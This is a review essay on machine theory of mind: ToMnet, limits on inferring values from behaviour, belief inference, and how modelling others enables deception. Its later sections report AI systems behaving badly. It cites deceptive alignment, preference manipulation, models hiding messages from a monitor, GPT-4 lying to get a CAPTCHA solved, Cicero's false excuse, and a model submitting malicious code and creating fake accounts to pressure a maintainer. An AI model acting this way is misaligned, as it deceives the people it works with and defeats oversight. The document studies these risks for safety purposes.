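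When many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can apply the planner to the reward to recover the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The pair without preferences is little more than the policy and a zero reward, so it is close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we cannot use simplicity to choose between $R$ and $-R$.

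They also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of a person is longer than these degenerate ones, because it must include how strongly each bias affects each judgement. For example, in anchoring, an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which any chosen pair is short. Despite both caveats, the reversed reward remains a problem in ordinary languages.

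Better prediction doesn't help, because the argument already assumes perfect prediction. A ToMnet that never made a mistake would predict $\pi$ exactly, but that would not determine which of the pairs was correct. False beliefs pose a different problem, because an observer can infer what the agent believed from whether it turns round at the green object, assuming that agents pursue what they want. No observation can establish that assumption, since the reversed pair predicts the same turn.

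It would help to have what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share some of these, since they often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning builds one in by assuming that the human acts to increase the reward.

Evidence from inside the agent can help too. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls, although Bob is betting as if his were stronger. She may want money and believe her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, from his confidence, that he will probably win. Her call fits both explanations. If she ran on code, the code could show which is right, because one program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards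 and call if it was high, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was low. Even then, someone would have to establish that a variable named "probability of winning" really means that, which is much harder in a brain.

Asking Alice would add data, but a machine would have to assume that she is sincere and knows her own values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people report their values.

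The result does not show that value learning must fail. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that current methods work on many well-specified problems, and the very modest assumption that people don't systematically pursue what they hate would rule out the reversed reward. Cases where people disagree about what counts as a mistake are harder. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, people gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A value learner would have to adopt one of these views, and it could not determine which from behaviour alone, however much it observed.

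### The case for inferring human beliefs

Human belief inference is one of 29 research directions that ARCHES examines for their possible effects on the risk of human extinction. Critch and Krueger explain it with a doctor, Alice, who prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. Her intern, Bob, knows about the allergy. If he assumed that her beliefs were correct, he would have to conclude that she wanted to harm the patient or that the allergy had gone. The sensible inference is that she doesn't know about the allergy, and he should ask her. A machine that learned Alice's preferences without modelling her beliefs would make the mistake of treating those beliefs as correct.

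Critch and Krueger see further uses for models of human beliefs. A machine that helps people think through a decision needs a model of what they already believe. One that mediates between people who disagree about a plan could identify where their beliefs differ. A machine that defers to people could also use such models. It could follow people's beliefs whenever they are more likely than it is to be right, or it could defer whenever they will later believe it should have. These rules give different results when people are wrong but still want the final say, for instance to keep machines under human control.

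Beliefs are only one of the things that affect how people act on their wants. If a law student with a poor memory fails an exam, the likely reason is ability, but if the student has a prodigious memory, the reason may be lack of motivation. Critch and Krueger describe preference learning as solving an equation that maps preferences to behaviour. Planning, attention and memory all affect that equation, as the planner does in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Critch and Krueger hope that cognitive science can narrow down the equation's form. That would supply some of the missing assumptions, although a description of how people think still wouldn't establish which of their habits are errors.

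ARCHES relies on 2011 work by Chris Baker and colleagues as evidence that people already interpret one another in this way. In that work, an observer looks for the beliefs and desires that would make an action sensible. As a machine method, ARCHES cites a 2018 study by Siddharth Reddy and colleagues, which inferred people's beliefs from their actions and included a test with 12 participants. Both start from a hand-written model of how agents decide. ARCHES does not cite ToMnet, in which Rabinowitz and his co-authors wanted the observer to learn that kind of structure for itself.

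Critch and Krueger call belief inference "dual use", meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful uses. A machine that can infer what people believe can also acquire what they know, and they regard the difficulty of absorbing human knowledge as one of the main barriers to AI systems that humanity could not stop. They also warn that a detailed model of a person shows what would convince that person of something false. Their further concern applies to models of human thinking in general. If independent safety testers use such models to simulate people, a developer who obtains them could tune a system to pass the tests.

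### Observers that explain artificial agents

The other use of an observer is to explain machines to people. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that people understand one another without knowing anything about each other's neurons. People instead use simpler descriptions, such as wants and beliefs, which are good descriptions if they help with prediction and planning. An observer could provide similar descriptions of artificial agents. It could also look for patterns nobody has described yet, which the researchers call "machine anthropology". But they still had to compare ToMnet's predictions for the two clusters of wall-followers to see how the two kinds differed.

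A description that predicts behaviour may still be wrong about what causes it. The belief reports in ToMnet's last experiment could have been wrong in this way. Roy and colleagues say in their paper on causal self-talk that explanations based only on behaviour face similar problems, and by that standard ToMnet does too.

They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A report is correlationally faithful to the extent that the agent's behaviour fits it, and causally faithful to the extent that changing the report changes the behaviour to match. The planted messages about the duck tested causal faithfulness.

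Simply feeding an agent's reports back into it did not produce causal faithfulness. The report $z_t$ comes from the memory $m_t$, so an agent that has both can ignore the report. Wiping the memory is the simplest form of causal self-talk. In general, the method replaces the memory with an earlier one, $m_{t'}$, and updates the agent with

$$m' = f(x_{t+1},\ z_t,\ m_{t'}), \qquad t' < t$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the agent's next observation. Now the report is the only record of what happened between $t'$ and $t$. Training can reward the agent for acting well from this state, or push it to recover either the memory or the actions it would otherwise have had. The last two versions need only recorded episodes.

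This gives researchers a readable belief that they can change and test, which ToMnet could not. However, they must be able to train the agent and need data that link its reports to meanings, whereas ToMnet can observe an agent that nobody can modify. For artificial agents, the method also offers some of the inside evidence that Alice's code provided. It does not work for learning human values, because nobody can rewind a person's memory in this way.

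### Do ToMnet-style observers hold up?

ToMnet predicted the behaviour of new agents well, but those agents came from the same species as the ones it was trained on. Rabinowitz and his co-authors left comparison with human judgements to future work. In the game Overcooked, ToMCAT's version of ToMnet brought no clear gain with a teammate it had not observed before.

The amount of training is another obstacle. According to Mao and colleagues, the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger objected that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant who learned this way would need some 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. This is a strong objection to ToMnet as an account of how children learn, but a weaker one to training machines on simulated agents, where data are easy to generate. Data for modelling human beliefs are harder to get, because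 records of people rarely include what they could see at the time.

*ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), contains a more direct critique. Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin of Oxford Brookes University built ToMnet-N, an open-source successor to ToMnet. It predicts one action at a time, drops the mental state net and trains on more varied maps. They hoped these changes would make it harder to succeed by memorising patterns. ToMnet-N predicted paths accurately and coped with a false-belief test, but they attribute this mostly to pattern recognition, noting that about 10% of the training data dealt with false beliefs.

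Their short paper gives no figures and describes no test that would distinguish pattern recognition from inferring mental states. The original experiments also weaken the point about training data, since a ToMnet trained without swaps made much the same predictions as one trained with them.

That control does not rule out every shortcut, meaning a simple rule that solves a task without the ability the task is supposed to test. In *Mind the gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) warn that networks could pass simulated false-belief tests by combining positions and distances, but they do not show that any network did. A rule such as "changes far from the agent matter less" would explain why ToMnet's predicted effect of a swap faded gradually. The rule would have to be flexible, because ToMnet also estimated how far each agent could see.

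ToMnet's mazes are poorly suited to settling this. Each sighted agent saw a fixed square around itself, so distance determined what it could see, and a network that learned about distance had in effect learned about sight. A better test would use agents that see only in the direction they face, or whose view can be blocked by walls. Aru and colleagues doubt that any single task can be decisive, because animals and even adult humans sometimes use shortcuts too. They recommend training agents in open-ended worlds with many tasks, then examining which parts of the network represent other agents.

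Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, defines a machine theory of mind as learning a mapping from agents to models. Each model takes a situation and returns "insights" about the agent, such as its intention, next decision or emotional state. ToMnet, with its embeddings and prediction net, roughly fits this definition.

ToMnet meets two of Cuzzolin's eight further principles, since it produces several kinds of output and expresses uncertainty as probabilities. But its weights stay fixed after training, while Cuzzolin wants learning to continue for life. It also does none of the other five things he wants of an observer, which are to start from a simulation of itself, combine such simulation with testing hypotheses about others, learn by interacting as well as watching, seek evidence when a case is ambiguous, and handle beliefs about beliefs.

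Cuzzolin draws the principles largely from research on people, so they describe a human-like theory of mind better than they show what a useful observer needs. The search for evidence is the principle most relevant to value learning, because a machine that can ask questions, as Bob should, does not have to guess what Alice knew. The definition deliberately leaves the form of the insights open and gives no rule for deciding which of two insights is correct when both fit everything the agent does.

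## The argument that the same skill helps agents deceive

Once Bob infers that Alice doesn't know about her patient's allergy, he can warn her. He needs the same inference to foresee her mistake and keep quiet so that she makes it. Keeping quiet for that purpose would be deception, which means causing or maintaining a false belief in another agent to serve one's own goal.

To deceive a target, an agent has to estimate what the target believes, predict how a message will change that belief, and predict what the target will then do. It also needs a reason to mislead. ToMnet meets only some of these requirements.

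| What deception takes | What ToMnet has |
|---|---|
| An estimate of the target's belief | Yes: it predicts mistaken moves and, in one version, belief reports |
| A prediction of how a message changes the belief | No: its mazes contain no messages |
| A prediction of what the target then does | In part: it predicts actions, but only for agents that find things out by exploring |
| A reason to mislead | No: only the accuracy of its predictions counts in training |

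ToMnet came closest to predicting the effect of a message when it predicted how an agent would react to a swap within that agent's view. A system that can predict which changes an agent will react to could use those predictions to decide when to hide a change. But someone would first have to give the system a way to act and a goal that the other agent's mistake would serve.

### Telling, keeping quiet and lying

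Suppose an observer has seen someone move an object that its partner is about to look for. The partner will miss the object with probability 0.9 unless the observer says where it is. Telling the partner lowers the observer's payoff by 0.1, and the partner then always finds the object. The table gives the observer's expected payoff, depending on what it wants.

| The observer gains 1 if the partner | Telling | Keeping quiet |
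|---|---|---|
| finds the object | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| misses the object | −0.1 | 0.9 |

Both observers have the same estimate of what the partner believes, and the best choice reverses.

But the helpful observer needs the estimate more than the hostile one does. Let $m$ be the probability that the partner will miss the object if the observer keeps quiet. The helpful observer gets 0.9 from telling and $1-m$ from silence, so it should speak only if $m$ is above 0.1, which means it has to judge whether the partner already knows. The hostile observer gets $m$ from silence and −0.1 from telling, so it should keep quiet whatever the partner believes. An indifferent observer, which gains nothing either way, would also keep quiet to avoid losing 0.1, so its silence would look exactly like the hostile observer's even though it isn't deception.

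Modelling the partner starts to pay for the hostile observer when it can lie. Say a false message also costs 0.1, and the partner believes it with probability $c$. A partner who believes it is sure to miss the object, and one who doesn't behaves as before. Lying then earns $c + (1-c)m - 0.1$, which beats silence when

$$c(1-m) > 0.1$$

At $m = 0.9$ a lie is never worth telling, because the partner is probably going to the wrong place anyway. At $m = 0.5$ it is worth telling if the probability $c$ that the partner will believe it is above 0.2. A liar therefore has to judge what the partner believes now and how the partner will respond to the message. The second judgement involves recursive beliefs, because $c$ falls if the partner suspects what the observer wants.

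*Understanding Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, follows a 1983 study of children by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner in treating deception as a sign of theory of mind. The reasoning is that a deceiver's plan depends on someone else holding a false belief. That seems right for planned deception, but trial and error can also produce misleading behaviour. Shearer and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to maximise its trading profits, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about the state of the market. An agent could learn this from profits alone, without representing what anyone believes. Machines without theory of mind could therefore still mislead people.

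### The dual-use argument

Dafoe and colleagues warn that research on cooperation may also improve coercion, by which they mean getting something from others through threats or force. They include deception among the coercive capabilities. Understanding someone helps an agent cooperate with them, but it also reveals their weaknesses. When interests partly conflict, a cooperative agent has to send messages that others will accept as honest and recognise dishonest ones, and both skills are also useful for lying. In the moved-object example, whatever makes the partner more willing to believe true messages may also raise $c$ for false ones.

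Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, applies the argument to people who use language models. A model that infers how much a user knows can pitch its explanation at the right level. It can also give worse answers when the user is unlikely to notice, and Street cites evidence that models already answer less accurately when the user seems less knowledgeable. A model that predicts how its answers will make people feel might tell them what they like to hear. In Street's clearest example of a false message, GPT-4 told a person that it had a visual impairment to get them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out.

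Psychological studies give some support to both sides of this argument. Street cites some in which children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, and others in which the ringleaders among school bullies have better theory of mind than their followers or victims.

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) calls theory of mind "dual-use", as Critch and Krueger called belief inference. He relies partly on Dafoe and colleagues for the claim that it helps agents cooperate. Ward adds that an agent that can care about what others want for their sake could also want them to be worse off. He also thinks nobody seriously doubted that advanced AI systems would understand human values. If he is right, the value-learning argument addresses the easier part of the problem, and getting a system to act on what it understands is harder.

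An agent may have a reason to mislead people even if its designer isn't hostile. Ward cites work by Carroll and colleagues on methods for learning people's preferences. These methods usually treat preferences as fixed, but interacting with an AI system can change them, so training may reward the system for manipulating the preferences it was supposed to learn. Ward also discusses deceptive alignment, in which a system with goals its makers didn't intend behaves well under supervision and pursues those goals once supervision weakens. Such a system would have to predict what its supervisors will believe about it.

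Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, also describes a risk to privacy. Researchers trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal states to identify characteristics of the person writing to it. The classifiers averaged 80% accuracy on real conversations and became more accurate as the conversations went on. This information would help a manipulator choose a message that a particular person will believe. Street and Nguyen do not cite the ToMnet paper in these arguments.

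Agents can also use the skill together to deceive a third party. Collusion is secret cooperation that harms someone else, and Nguyen warns that it could defeat safety schemes in which AI systems check one another. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024), one language model had to hide a message for another in harmless-looking text while a third model monitored the exchange. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, and the older GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time. The sender has to find words that one reader will decode and the other will read as ordinary text, which is a demanding use of theory of mind if the model does it by predicting both readers.

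Collusion can also arise from much simpler abilities than theory of mind. Assad and colleagues (2020) reported that when petrol stations in Germany adopted software that adjusted prices to competitors' prices, the weather and other data, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. They took this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to keep prices high. In *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported that agents inside OpenAI communicated and collaborated before an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cooperation of this kind can be dangerous whether or not the agents model human beliefs.

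### Whether gains in deceptive skill cancel out

Dafoe and colleagues accept that cooperative and coercive skills are hard to separate, but they still expect large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill to leave people better off on balance. Their main argument is that mutual gains in coercive skill tend to cancel, much as two chess players who both train remain evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They consider this most convincing where coercion only moves wealth from one party to another. For destructive capabilities they rely on deterrence, citing nuclear weapons as an example. They also note that larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better historically than small parasitic ones.

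The chess comparison assumes that both players train. Take two agents, A and B, with skills $s_A$ and $s_B$ at modelling each other. Suppose that every unit of skill, whoever has it, earns both agents $g$ through better cooperation, and that the more skilled agent takes $t$ from the other for every unit of its lead:

$$U_A = g(s_A + s_B) + t(s_A - s_B)$$

$$U_B = g(s_A + s_B) - t(s_A - s_B)$$

If both skills rise by one unit, the transfer stays the same and each agent gains $2g$, as Dafoe and colleagues expect. If only A's skill rises, A gains $g + t$ and B gains $g - t$. With $g = 1$ and $t = 3$, A is 4 better off and B is 2 worse off, so the total still rises. But if cooperation improves only when both sides understand each other better, A gains 3, B loses 3, and the total doesn't change. Any money B then spends on protecting itself is a loss to the pair.

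The gap also changes what A wants. Dafoe and colleagues say that agents have an interest in helping others become better cooperators. In this model, an extra unit of skill for B changes A's payoff by $g - t$, or −2, so A would rather B stayed as it was. Their reply depends on gains being broadly distributed, and an agent that is ahead may have a reason to prevent that.

Simulated negotiations suggest that an agent can benefit from having a more advanced theory of mind than its counterpart. Street describes a 2022 study by de Weerd and colleagues in which agents scored higher with each further order of theory of mind, up to the fifth. ("I think that you think" counts as two orders.) Street also cites evidence that most people reach their limit at about five orders, which is lower than the seven levels cited by Dafoe and colleagues. Nguyen reports that language models have outperformed people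 on sixth-order questions. Answering such questions is easier than negotiating, but it is at least plausible that machines will come to model people much better than people model machines. Street worries about a more immediate problem, which is that people with access to a skilled negotiating assistant could take advantage of those without one.

A one-sided gain doesn't have to hurt the other side. In *ToM2Vec*'s negotiation game, the model that had learned to guess its partner's reasoning reached more deals and also scored higher itself. Much depends on how large $t$ is compared with $g$, which designers can influence. Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for tools that favour honest communication, such as trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that verifies observations. In the moved-object example, verifying the location would allow a true report to be accepted and bring $c$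 close to zero for a lie, but it wouldn't help with an observer that keeps quiet.

They also think that cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff, probably favours cooperation, since an agent can ignore messages that don't benefit it. That protection is weaker against a much better deceiver, because the target has to notice that listening is harming it.

### How well language models track beliefs and mislead

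Language models have done well on some standard tests of theory of mind for several years. According to Nguyen, one study found them level with children aged seven to ten, and another found GPT-4 comparable to adults on some tests, including false belief and irony. But most models did poorly on harder tests made for language models, such as FANToM and ToMBench, and simple changes to familiar stories caused mistakes. Those results come from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* describes researchers still designing new tests to measure the skill more reliably.

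Researchers could read from a model's internal states what a character in a story believed, and altering those states changed the model's answers to false-belief questions. This causal test is evidence that the answers do not come only from surface patterns in the question. In work by Bortoletto and colleagues that Nguyen cites, even a very small model accurately represented the facts from an all-knowing point of view. Larger models and those with further training did better overall.

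Language models seem to have become better at deception as their general ability improved. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies, while a version of GPT-3 failed even in simple scenarios. In Hoodwinked, a game in which players try to identify a killer among them, GPT-4 went uncaught as the killer more often than smaller models did. In the similar game Werewolf, a system that combined GPT-4 with a policy based on rewards won as often as people did when playing the deceptive role.

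These comparisons can't isolate theory of mind, because GPT-4 was better than its predecessors at nearly everything. The survey leaves open whether size, memorised text or newer training methods explain the improvement. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model but teach only one to model its partner. It would then count each copy's lies as well as its points in a game that rewards both honesty and betrayal. The games also give the model a reason to mislead, because a player in the role of killer loses by confessing. Nguyen cites other experiments in which models deceived their users under pressure or misled evaluators about their own capabilities.

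Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, is an older example of a system that both cooperated and misled. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can break them, so it had to win people's trust through messages. In a well-known example of its dishonesty, which Ward repeats, Cicero explained a late reply by saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The statement was false, but it is weak evidence of theory of mind. People often give excuses like this, and a language model trained on human conversation could produce one without estimating what the other player believed. Cicero's victories don't show that it was a skilled deceiver either. Nguyen cites a 2024 assessment by Wongkamjan and colleagues, which found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Cicero does show that a system built for a game with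 alliances won't necessarily be truthful with its allies.

### Understanding harm and avoiding it

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a case in July 2026 in which a model's actions did not match its answers. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

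Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. They paused the model just before it submitted the code and added to its notes up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added more, the model more often said, when they asked it separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued to attack just as often.

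The model may have understood the harm and given it too little weight, which is the simplest reading. It may also have failed to use, while working, a belief that it could state when questioned, because while attacking it often reasoned on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated, and often didn't consider harm at all. The remedy would be to change what the model cares about in the first case and what it keeps in mind in the second. Most tests of theory of mind in language models would miss both failures because they consist of questions and answers. A direct instruction had more effect than the facts about the maintainer. When the researchers also added a section to the notes telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.
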